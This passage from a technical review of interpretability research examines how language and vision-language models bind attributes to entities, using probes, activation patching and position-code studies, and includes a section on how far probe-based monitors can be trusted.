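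Most surprisingly, a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, reached 100 per cent swap success in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to train as the transformer. It also reached 100 per cent on a task with two entities and their attributes. Attention is therefore not necessary for abstract codes in these tasks. But the perceptron received the whole sequence at once, with each token in a fixed position that had its own weights, so it never had to find an item whose location could vary. The intervention also had to add the swap vector to the network's entire hidden state, because the perceptron has no separate vector for each token. The swap may therefore have changed a code for the whole pattern rather than a symbol attached to one item.

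Even the small transformers reproduced only the first stage of Llama's circuit. They had symbol abstraction heads, but applied the pattern by rotating the representations of the two candidate words into different directions at the last token, so that the correct word lay in the direction the output layer reads. Li and Webb suspect that the other two stages need a greater variety of patterns.

### Beyond short templates

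Some circuits do work across different wordings. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement that also works in natural sentences and with held-out nouns and verbs. Activations generally transferred between sentence templates, but those from the simplest template did not transfer to the others. However, an agreement circuit only has to pass on whether the subject is singular or plural, while a binding circuit has to keep several items distinct.

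The main reason for doubt is the small number of items. The stories about beliefs have two characters and the rebinding texts mostly have three boxes, so order is enough to identify every item. Order was not enough in the lists of 20 items that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested. The rebinding study found the same flow of information with more boxes and with a second, irrelevant swap, but it did not test long lists, objects whose names span several tokens, or more than one relevant swap.

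The method of retrieval may carry over between templates better than the particular heads do. In CodeLlama-13B, the heads that attach an object to a box in the initial description are mostly different from those that attach it after an instruction to put it there, but both sets pass on the object's position in the same subspace. A list of heads from one template could therefore miss most of the heads that serve the same function in another, while a test of the shared subspace would still work.

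These mechanisms are also hard to recognise in ordinary text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied individual heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku across a wide range of text. One head appears to retrieve whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as a label in a classification task or a speaker in a dialogue. It had previously seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most was a multiple-choice question.

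Another head compares places. It was tested on 185 constructed sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. In ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

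## Binding information that can be decoded but is not used

Attention heads sometimes copy information about one thing to an unrelated token, such as information about Zambia to the word "a". A probe can decode such a copy even if the model never uses it. So a probe that decodes "Alice is tall" from an activation may be reading a copy that doesn't affect the model's answers about Alice.

### Two characters at one token

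Researchers have studied such copies in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. They gave it descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait, and recorded its activations at the four full stops in each description. They trained a multi-slot probe on these activations to read the traits of the characters mentioned so far.

The probe applies the same few linear classifiers, called slots, at every token. Each slot predicts a trait from an activation. The probe also learns routing probabilities, which determine the slot it uses to read a given character's trait at a given token. If the model stored every character's trait in the same way, one slot would be enough.

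The probe was right 30 per cent of the time with one slot, 47 per cent with two and 54 per cent with three. Further slots added little. One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the previous character. The weights of these two slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so the activations encode the current and previous characters in largely separate directions. For example, in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the activations for Bob's sentence contain both "this character is cool" and "the previous character is tall".

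The accuracies look low because they cover every character mentioned so far. Eight descriptions give 36 pairs of a current character and a character introduced so far, including the current one. A probe that decoded only the current character would get 8 of these right, or 22 per cent, and one that also decoded the previous character would get 15, or 42 per cent. Chance guesses and weaker traces of other characters, especially the first in the list, can account for the rest.

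The second slot brought a similar gain in Llama-3.3-70B and in a much smaller Qwen model. Both codes also appeared in dialogues where the user and the model took turns describing characters. The previous-character code looks much like the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predicted.

### Which answers depend on the copy

To test whether the model uses the previous-character code, the researchers changed it and asked the model four kinds of question about lists of short sentences, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave."

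The researchers asked the model who came after Alice in a list of characters, where the right answer was Bob. They then ran the model on a second list, with Alice and Carol swapped, and copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from that run into the original one. Those two sentences are the same in both lists, but in the second list David follows Alice. The patch pushed the answer from "Bob" towards "David". It had more effect on the attention heads' keys than on the content they copy, which suggests that a head finds the answer by attending to a token marked "the previous character is Alice".

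The model also uses this code to decide whether neighbouring characters have opposite traits. At the word "cool", the researchers added the vector

$$\Delta = 0.1\,\big(v_{\text{prev}}(\text{uncool}) - v_{\text{prev}}(\text{tall})\big),$$

where $v_{\text{prev}}(x)$ is the average activation at a trait word when the previous character has trait $x$. This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the opposite vector made it less likely. The effect appeared when they changed the inputs to the MLPs but not when they changed the keys and copied content, so the MLPs seem to compare the two traits at that token. Copying activations from a list with a real conflict would have been less informative, because those activations might already have contained the conclusion that there was a conflict.

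The result was different for the other two questions. For "Is anyone tall?", the researchers started with a list in which nobody was tall and copied in activations from a list in which Alice was. Copying the activations for Alice's sentence made "yes" more likely, but copying those for Bob's sentence, which encoded that the previous character was tall, had almost no effect. For "Who is tall?", they used a second list in which Alice and Carol had swapped traits. Copying the activations for Alice's and Carol's sentences changed the name the model gave, but copying those for Bob's and David's did not.

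These null results are more convincing than most because interventions on the same code did change the answers to the first two questions. The result for "Is anyone tall?" is especially clear, since the copy was the only sign of a tall character in the activations. In the test with "Who is tall?", Alice's own tokens still encoded that she was tall, so the model might use the copy as a backup if the original were missing. All four tests also required an immediate answer. A model that reasons in writing can repeat a character's name and trait before answering, which puts them back in the current-character code.

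Ignoring the copy may help the model answer simple questions correctly. If a head searching for "tall" responded to the copy at Bob's tokens, it might well retrieve the name "Bob".

### Two bindings on one word

Keeping information about two characters at one token is different from binding both to the same word. The researchers tested this with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a statement about who prepares or consumes what. At "food", the model has to record that Alice prepares it and Bob consumes it. It can't record this earlier, because neither name can attend to later words.

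The test had 100 pairs of sentences with four questions each. A model that guessed between the two objects would be right half the time, and one that stored one of the two bindings for each object and guessed the other would score 75 per cent. Qwen3-32B barely exceeded chance. Larger open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B, also made regular errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

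In one control, each sentence stated a single relation ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), and most models were almost perfect. The other control put the object first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob."), so the model can store one relation at "Alice" and the other at "Bob". Accuracy was again substantially higher than in the main test. This fits the idea that models have difficulty storing two bindings on one token. However, the main test's construction, "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", is much rarer than either control's, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the gap.

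The test also doesn't show how the successful models pass it. They might have a conjunctive code for "Alice prepares", use separate slots at "food", or move one of the relations to the full stop. Newer models have replaced both of the successful ones, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models.

### Correct bindings behind wrong answers

When a model gets a binding wrong, its answer doesn't reveal whether it lost the pairing or failed to retrieve it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, show this with a simple model of recall. Let $s$ be the probability that the model still has the pairing, $a$ the probability that it retrieves the pairing if so, and $b$ the probability of guessing correctly otherwise. Its accuracy is

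$$p = b + (1-b)\,s\,a.$$

If there are 25 possible answers, $b$ is 0.04. An accuracy of 52 per cent then means that $s \times a = 0.5$. The model may have kept every pairing and retrieved half of them, or kept half of the pairings and retrieved all of those.

A probe can help separate these cases. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open-weight models lists of eight nouns, each paired at random with an action word. Each list was followed by 64 random tokens and a question about which action was paired with one of the nouns. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the right action from the activation at the end of the question, chose the layer using a second set of texts, and tested the probe on a third.

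Fourteen models made enough errors for a reliable estimate. When these models answered wrongly, the probe found the right action 32 per cent of the time on average. Guessing among the eight actions in the text would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The probe's accuracy on these errors ranged from 8 per cent for Pythia-410M to 65 per cent for OPT-1.3B.

Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and asked about each noun in turn. The probe predicted the right action about half the time, while a probe that did not use the question would have been right one time in eight. The probe therefore could not have relied only on which words were present.

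When the evidence for a pairing is weak, a probe and a model that both read it imperfectly will each be right in some cases where the other is wrong. The models therefore did not necessarily hold a clear record of the pairing in a third of their errors. Comparing the accuracy of probe and model over all questions gives a better idea of how much information goes unused. For Pythia-1.4B, the probe was right on 71 per cent of questions in the test that varied the noun, while the model answered 26 per cent correctly in the main test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right 52 per cent of the time and the model 57 per cent. Pythia clearly fails to use much of the information in its activations, but Qwen may be using about as much as the probe can find.

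Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, state this criterion in terms of information. Let $V$ be the correct value, $H$ the activation and $Y$ the model's answer. The available information is $I(V;H)$ and the used information is $I(V;Y)$. A probe's output $f(H)$ can't contain more information about $V$ than $H$ does, so

$$I(V;H) - I(V;Y) \ge I(V;f(H)) - I(V;Y).$$

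If the right-hand side is positive, the model's answer leaves out information that its activation contains.

In one task, a text assigns one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with filler after each, and the model must then give the word for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often gave a wrong word from the set of possible answers. A probe on the last layer recovered the right word in 74 per cent of these errors, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. With 512 tokens, it recovered the right word in 39 per cent of errors. But the question was always about KEY1, so the probe could have learned to find the first word assigned rather than the word that belonged to KEY1.

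Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens almost eliminated the errors. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This is a practical remedy, but it doesn't show that the model can retrieve the distant assignment, because repetition puts a copy nearby.

### Detecting and repairing the errors

Ravulapalli and colleagues used disagreement between the probe and the model to detect the model's errors. Their score is the probe's confidence if its reading matches the model's answer, and the negative of that confidence if it doesn't. On average, this score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 7.9 percentage points more often than the model's own confidence did. The probe's confidence alone gave almost no improvement (0.3 points), because the probe can be confidently right when the model is wrong.

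The disagreement score was only 2.5 points better than entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. The uncertainty range for that difference includes zero. Entropy is simpler because it requires no probe, but the probe has the advantage of also providing a different answer.

To see whether this answer could repair the error, the researchers changed the activation $h$ at the end of the question. If the model was about to answer $e$ and the probe read $c$, they replaced $h$ with

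$$h + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\mu_c - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_c - \mu_e \rVert},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation in texts where the right answer is $c$. When the probe agreed with the model, they changed nothing. These tests used six pairs followed by 256 tokens resembling computer code. In the table, "with correct target" means that the researchers used the true answer in place of the probe's reading.

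| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Errors repaired (%) | Correct answers kept (%) | Errors repaired with correct target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32 | 75 | 67 | 93 | 94 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 69 | 65 | 79 | 88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49 | 76 | 63 | 89 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36 | 47 | 29 | 79 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 42 | 31 | 64 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25 | 29 | 10 | 86 | 18 |
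| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89 | 91 | 38 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89 | 90 | 52 | 94 | 100 |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same length repaired between 2 and 18 per cent of errors, so the vector's direction mattered. The method worked less well in a second implementation, which used one fixed site in the network and repaired at most 19 per cent of errors in four small models from outside the Pythia family.

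The repair shows that the probe's readings are useful, but it is weak evidence that the models use the binding the probe found. Pushing an activation towards $\mu_c$ favours the answer $c$ whether or not the text pairs $c$ with the noun in the question. With the correct target, the push repaired at least 88 per cent of errors in six models, and in many of these the probe must also have missed the right action. The intervention therefore has much the same effect as replacing the model's answer with the probe's.

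A related test on six models supports the same conclusion. The researchers inserted the pair decoded by the probe into the text before the question, and accuracy rose by 21 points on average. Inserting a wrong pair lowered accuracy by 10 points. The models tended to answer according to whichever pair they were given.

The probe was also less useful when a later instruction overwrote a pairing, with accuracy close to chance on the examples Pythia-1.4B got wrong.

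### What a monitor can conclude

Binding information that a model does not use can help or mislead a monitor, depending on the monitor's purpose. If the model misreports what a text says, a correct binding decoded from its activations can reveal the error. The propositional probes, for example, stayed closer to the text than the model's answers did. But the same binding may give a wrong prediction of what the model will do, because the model will act on other information.

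Because of the previous-character code, a monitor that finds "tall" at Bob's tokens may attribute the trait to Bob when it belongs to the character before him. Labels for sparse autoencoder latents can be wrong for the same reason. A latent for "the previous character is tall" would be active in sentences about people of any height, and the reason for its activity would be in the preceding sentence.

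Dawlah and colleagues compared the full residual stream with a small subspace of word-related directions that other researchers have proposed for monitoring. Linear probes on the full stream could tell almost without error whether the doctor gave or received treatment. Probes on the word-related subspace did worse than probes on a random subspace of the same size. Removing its ten most active directions specifically damaged binding in only one of three models. A monitor limited to this subspace would therefore miss who did what to whom even when the model represents it.

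A developer also can't count on correcting whatever a probe detects. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to recognise descriptions of medical emergencies and other hazards. The best probe ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98 per cent of the time, but the model itself flagged only 65 of 144 hazards. At its strongest setting, their best correction method fixed 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 hazards it had previously flagged. The probe may be worse at recognising hazards than it seems, though. A physician had written 132 of the hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, and the rest were real patient messages. A probe that only told the two sources apart would score 83 per cent on the same measure.

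A probe's weights also don't show which information the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones into SAE latents. Only 22 of the 200 latents that mattered most to the probe were also among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for 16 latents that ranked high only for the probe and 1 per cent for 16 random ones. Their task did not involve binding, but the same comparison would work for a probe that decodes pairings.

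Changing one binding while leaving the others alone gives better evidence that a model uses the binding information. Ravulapalli and Chadha propose that such an edit should change the answer about that entity in the predicted way and leave answers about other entities unchanged. An equally strong edit unrelated to the binding should not have the same effect. Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps come close to this standard, particularly because swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers. The test has to cover each kind of question that matters, since Qwen3-32B uses its previous-character code for "Who came after Alice?" but not for "Who is tall?"

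Even a successful intervention doesn't show that the fact is stored where the researchers intervened. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that the words around a name can affect whether a model copies it correctly, although they generally don't contain the name's information. Later tokens use them to locate the name. Similarly, in "Alice is tall", a probe for the trait would find nothing at "Alice", although that token can contain the tag by which the model later finds "tall". A monitor that ignored "Alice" because the probe failed there would miss half of the binding.

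## Binding errors in vision-language models and their internal causes

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns an image into a vector for each patch, and a language model processes these vectors as tokens alongside a question. If the model reports a red circle in a picture of a red square and a blue circle, the encoder may have lost the information about which color belongs to which shape, or the language model may have failed to use it.

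CLIP only measures how similar an image's vector is to a caption's, so researchers test it with two captions that use the same words but pair them differently. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) compared such models to an unordered list of words. Koishigarina and colleagues summarise this work as showing that CLIP often pairs attributes with objects arbitrarily. However, when there were two objects, they could recover the pairing from CLIP's image vector using probes, so CLIP seems to lose the pairing when it compares the image with the caption.

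In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested models that answer in words, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models always detected a green circle among red ones, however many there were. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew.

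The models also described scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted "feature triplets", such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which could lead a model to report a yellow X. If no two objects are identical, the number of triplets is

$$T = \sum_i (c_i - 1)(s_i - 1),$$

where $c_i$ is the number of objects with the colour of object $i$, and $s_i$ the number with its shape. Nine objects that combine three colours and three shapes in every possible way contain 36 triplets, while nine objects that share no colours or shapes contain none. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets.

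This suggests that similar objects interfere with each other, but the error score also counted misread colours and objects the model left out. The triplet count also excludes some possible misbindings. For example, a red square and a blue circle form no triplets, but a model can still swap their colours.

### Separating misbinding from other mistakes

A model can detect objects well but assign properties to them poorly. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B scored between 82 and 87 per cent on a test of which objects were present, but was close to chance on two other kinds of question in a classification that includes binding errors. Identifying a misbinding also requires knowing where the wrong answer came from.

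*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 524 images, mostly photographs, each showing a row of three to six objects of one kind, such as cars or cups. A question might ask for the colour of the leftmost car, or of the car to the right of the red one. A wrong answer counts as misbinding if it gives the colour or position of another car in the row. A colour that none of the cars has counts as a different kind of error.

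For questions that ask for a colour, Xu and colleagues also cropped the images around the relevant object and reworded the questions to match. The last two columns of the table compare the results for these questions.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions (%) | Misbinding, all questions (%) | Misbinding, colour questions, full image (%) | Misbinding, colour questions, cropped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
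| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4 | 34.0 | 34.3 | 15.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2 | 19.0 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 13.7 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 9.0 |

The cropped images provide something like psychologists' correction for guessing. When the other cars are mostly out of view, a model that names one of their colours has probably misidentified the colour of the car shown. Such mistakes were common, as the models named the colour of a cropped object correctly only 67 to 72 per cent of the time. Subtracting the rate of these errors on cropped images leaves 19 percentage points of misbinding for LLaVA-1.5, 11 for MiniCPM and 5 for LLaVA-OneVision. Little or nothing remains for the other four models, including the two commercial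 ones.

This correction is rough, because a crop can include part of a neighbour, and it changes the scale of the picture and the wording of the question. Xu and colleagues suggest that the commercial models may have done worse on the crops because they lacked context. Still, the 5.8 per cent for Gemini-3.5-Flash is not good evidence that it misbinds at that rate. The test also counts any wrong position in the row as misbinding, even if the model failed to recognise the colour in the question.

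About 80 per cent of the misbindings involved an adjacent object, but random errors would often do so too, since most rows had only three objects. In a row of $n$, a randomly chosen other object is a neighbour with probability $2/n$, which averages about 60 per cent over the objects in this test. Questions about the car next to the red one also make "red" an easy mistake by naming the neighbour's colour. Some preference for neighbours probably remains after allowing for both effects, and it resembles the way language models confuse nearby items in a long list.

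*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) tested models on displays of 4 to 32 items. The models found targets with a unique feature almost without error. When the target was a combination of features, accuracy fell as the number of items grew, gradually for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking and steeply for GPT-4o and o4-mini. People's accuracy stayed near 98 per cent because the display remained visible until they answered, so they could take longer over the harder searches.

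Newer models therefore seem to misbind less often, but stronger models have appeared since these tests. Huang and colleagues cite five earlier studies in which models did worse when scenes were cluttered or objects shared features. Most research on internal causes examines the same two conditions in small open-weight models.

### Position as a binding tag

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for the visual counterpart of binding IDs in Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave the model an image of a grid of coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one of them, and the model had to describe the remaining one. At the final token, the activations in layers 19 and 20 mainly reflected that object's position. Its colour and shape became prominent only in layers 23 to 27. The model seemed to identify the object's position first and then use it to retrieve the colour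 and shape.

They tested this with pictures of two objects, A and B, and a caption that already mentioned A, so the correct continuation was B. They then took attention head outputs from a second picture, in which A and B had swapped places, and inserted them into the run on the first. If a head passes on B's location, the patch should direct the model to where B stands in the second picture. In the first picture A stands there, so the model should describe A again. Heads in layers 18 to 21 had this effect. Another group, mostly in layers 21 to 27, retrieved the features at the chosen location.

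Assouel and colleagues call the location code a position ID. They swapped the position IDs of two objects much as Feng and Steinhardt swapped tags in text, but used the average difference between the attention keys at the two locations. After the swap, when asked for the colour of one shape, the model gave the colour of the other in 93 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of locations. The same vectors worked for pictures with different contents, so they encode location rather than colour or shape.

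*Visual symbolic mechanisms* also links these codes to errors. Assouel and colleagues compared pictures whose objects shared few features with pictures showing every combination of three colours and three shapes, or of four colours and four shapes. Position IDs were weaker when objects shared more features. The researchers replaced the final token's activation at layer 18 with an average from pictures where objects shared few features and the missing object was in the same place.

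| Grid | Few shared features (%) | Many shared features (%) | Many shared features, after replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99 | 89 | 94 |
| 4 × 4 | 79 | 59 | 70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. But it also gave the model the missing object's location, which could improve accuracy whatever had caused the error. A better control would insert an average from the harder pictures with the same target location. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from supplying the right location rather than a stronger code.

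It is also unclear how many of these errors were misbindings. In the harder condition, the picture contained every combination of the colours and shapes, so a model that gave a wrong combination of them was naming an object that was present but already described in the caption. The model may have lost track of which object the caption had left out, without mispairing any features. A model could also find the answer from the caption alone, by working out which combination was missing.

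### Where the position codes come from

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traced such codes to the vision encoder. The models were shown pictures of three objects in a row or column and asked what was to the left of, right of, above or below another object. Linear probes trained on the objects' patches decoded which of the three places each object occupied. When applied to the background, the same probes gave consistent labels across whole strips of the picture, so the empty space above and below the left-hand object was also labelled "left".

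Swapping only the patches of the left and right squares did not reliably change the model's choice, but swapping the squares together with their strips did. An SAE or activation patch that covered only the objects would therefore miss part of the code. When the researchers removed the location information from the encoder's output, the language model formed a weaker code of its own at the objects' patches, and accuracy stayed above chance.

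Cui, Prakash and colleagues then tried to repair mistakes about photographs by adding the probes' directions to all the image tokens, without telling the model where the objects were. This corrected 40 per cent of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 54 per cent of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10 and 13 per cent for random directions. Overall accuracy rose from 53 to 72 per cent and from 60 to 82 per cent, but these figures are harder to interpret, because they match what one gets by adding the corrected answers and assuming that no right answer became wrong. The researchers also chose how strongly to add the directions separately for each question, though the gains persisted when they chose the strength on one set of questions and tested it on another.

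These were mistakes about spatial relations, such as whether a cup is left of a plate. They show that a weak location code can cause such errors, but not that it makes a model give the cup the plate's colour.

### Overlap between concept vectors

Another explanation starts with how models represent objects that share features. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of 36 coloured shapes in three models. For a red square, for example, they averaged the activations from pictures of a single red square in different places, subtracted the average for all objects, and scaled the result to length 1. Objects that shared a colour or shape had more similar vectors than objects that shared neither.

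To check that the models use these vectors, they replaced one concept with another in every image token $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v_A)\,v_A + (h \cdot v_A)\,v_B.$$

An edit from "red" to "blue" made Qwen2.5-VL describe a red rose as blue. The table gives success rates for such edits on photographs and for edits that changed one coloured shape into another in a picture with several objects. An edit of the second kind counted as successful only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third object correctly.

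| Edit | Source of vectors | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | InternVL2.5-8B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Averages | 85 | 88 | 96 |
| Colour | Probes | 4 | 61 | 4 |
| Coloured shape | Averages | 78 | 36 | 75 |
| Coloured shape | Probes | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The probes' vectors predict a property but hardly control it. The successful edits show that the averaged vectors do affect what the model reports. But turning a red square into a blue triangle changes which features are present, so these edits don't show how the model pairs features.

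Savietto and colleagues then asked the models whether a particular coloured shape was in a picture of 2 to 40 objects. For each picture, they found the distractor whose vector was most similar to the target's. The more similar it was, the less accurate the models were, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. High similarity made the models miss targets and report ones that weren't there.

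These correlations use averages over groups of pictures, so they are stronger than correlations for single answers would be. The similarities also fall into distinct groups according to whether two objects share a colour, a shape or neither. The measure may therefore reflect little more than whether some distractor shares a feature with the target, which was already known to matter. The measure also rises with the number of objects, since a larger set is more likely to include a close match.

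The measure also doesn't isolate misbinding. A model that reports an absent purple heart because of misbinding has combined purple from one object with the heart shape from another. But the similarity score depends on only the closest object, so a model that mistook a purple star for a purple heart would produce the same correlation without combining features from two objects.

### How the two explanations fit together

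The two accounts describe different steps, and overlapping concept vectors may explain why position IDs weaken when objects share features. Assouel and colleagues don't know the cause, but their results suggest that the model finds an object's location by comparing its description with the image. If so, overlapping vectors would make that comparison less precise.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an attention head looks for a green T, and its scores are proportional to the similarity between vectors: 1 for the green T, 1/2 for an object with one matching feature and 0 for the rest. With $n$ objects that share one feature and $m$ that share none, the green T receives the share

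$$w = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + n\,e^{\beta/2} + m}$$

of the head's attention, where $\beta$ sets how sharply it focuses. Let $\beta$ be 8, a value chosen for illustration. Among 49 objects that share neither feature, the green T receives 98 per cent of the attention. If 33 of them share one feature, its share falls to 62 per cent. The head then copies a mixture of locations, and the next step may retrieve features from the wrong place.

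*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found part of this pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In pictures of 50 objects, the model attended more to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither. The link between the steps remains untested. Testing it would require reducing the overlap between two concept vectors, then checking whether the position IDs became sharper and the errors rarer.

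The accounts would compete if position IDs could fail even when objects share no features. Some evidence suggests they can, since accuracy fell from 99 per cent in 3 × 3 grids to 79 per cent in 4 × 4 grids even when objects shared few features. But the larger grids had 16 objects and only nine colours, so some objects had to share a colour. Crowded location codes and shared features may both contribute to the errors.

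Campbell and colleagues infer from the errors that these models have reusable features, since separate codes for each combination would not interfere with each other. The geometry of Qwen2.5-VL's representations supports this inference. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that the similarities between its representations of coloured letters had a correlation of 0.93 with the ideal pattern for reusable features and 0.63 with the ideal pattern for unrelated combinations. However, these measurements come from pictures of one object, where a model needs no binding, so they don't rule out additional codes for combinations in crowded scenes.

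### Looking at one object at a time

If interference between objects causes the errors, models should improve when they process objects separately. Campbell and colleagues tested this by showing each of three pairs of objects in its own image. GPT-4V's accuracy at reporting all the objects' features rose from 85 to 100 per cent. Splitting the image removes other objects, but it also simplifies the task in other ways. For example, the model no longer has to work out which objects form a pair.

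Haputhanthri and colleagues left the image unchanged and trained models to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour, in that order, before answering. They first studied Molmo-7B, which its developers had already trained to point to objects by writing coordinates. As the model wrote each object's coordinates, its attention moved to that object, although the training had not specified where it should attend. Attention followed the coordinates most closely in layer 19. When the researchers substituted the attention pattern for one object while the model was writing the coordinates of another, the output shifted towards the first object. This effect was also strongest in layer 19, in a group of heads they call search heads.

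Further patches showed that the model kept track of its progress. If its attention skipped ahead to a later object, it continued from there and left out the objects in between. If its attention went back to an earlier object, it did not repeat the objects it had already listed.

They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 search pictures, each with 50 objects and at most one target. One version learned to answer directly and another to point first. Both were nearly perfect on pictures with one target, but only the pointing version still worked when there were more targets. In a counting task, they trained models on 6 to 10 objects and tested them on 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to zero, whereas the pointing version generalised well.

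These tests show that the direct version had learned a shortcut, but not all of them show that it had misbound features. A picture with 50 copies of the target has no distractors to confuse with it. The pointing version also attended much less to distractors and more to the target, which is more relevant to binding. The benefit did not come just from writing more. Several control versions also wrote long answers, for example with dots instead of coordinates or with each description before its coordinates, but writing the coordinates immediately before the description worked best.

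Pointing resembles the serial attention of feature integration theory. In the search task, the model stops when it reaches the target, so it should list about half as many objects when the target is present as when it is absent. Treisman and Gelade looked for the same ratio in people's search times. But the model would show this ratio because its training examples stop at the target, so the ratio is not independent evidence that it searches as people do.

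Attention in monkeys also acts on the visual neurons themselves, whereas Molmo's vision encoder has processed the whole picture before the model outputs its first coordinate, so pointing can change only what the language model reads from the patches. The success of pointing therefore suggests that the patches still contain the pairing and that the language model does not retrieve it reliably. This agrees with the probe results, which recovered far more from separate patches than from a single summary vector.

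### Lines across the picture

In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used a remedy that needs no training. They drew three horizontal lines across each picture, numbered the four rows and told the model to scan them in order. The table shows results for flat synthetic pictures.

| Task and measure | GPT-4o: before | GPT-4o: with lines | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: before | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: with lines |
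|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (score from 0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Counting (% correct) | 12.0 | 38.8 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| Description (errors per scene) | 1.94 | 1.62 | 3.01 | 2.20 |

The search score is the harmonic mean of accuracy with and without a target, so a model that always answers "no" scores zero. If GPT-4o never reported an absent target, its scores imply that it found 32 per cent of the targets without the lines and 57 per cent with them. A model can miss a target without misbinding features, so scene description is a more direct test of binding. The lines helped less consistently on that task. They barely changed the number of errors in GPT-4o's descriptions of three-dimensional scenes (7.91 without the lines and 7.98 with them), and they made Llama 4's descriptions worse.

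Drawing lines on the image helped GPT-4o more than asking it to think step by step in all four of the paper's tasks, which also included spatial relations. It also worked better than asking the model to divide the image into four imaginary rows. But Izadi and colleagues found that different parts of the method helped with different tasks. Without the row numbers, counting accuracy fell from 32 to 19 per cent, close to the 17 per cent without any lines, while the search score hardly changed (0.73 to 0.70). Columns raised the search score even more than rows but did not improve counting. The numbers may have helped the model keep track of where it was in the image, which is a different problem from binding features together.

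The lines are weaker causal evidence than pointing because they change both the input to the vision encoder and the order in which the language model reads it, so their effect doesn't show where the failure occurs. Xu and colleagues also got mixed results when they had models list the objects before answering, in tests on rows of similar objects. Listing reduced InternVL3's misbinding rate from 14.0 to 9.7 per cent, but LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 54 to 32 per cent, perhaps because it handled the longer instructions badly.

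### Prediction or explanation afterwards

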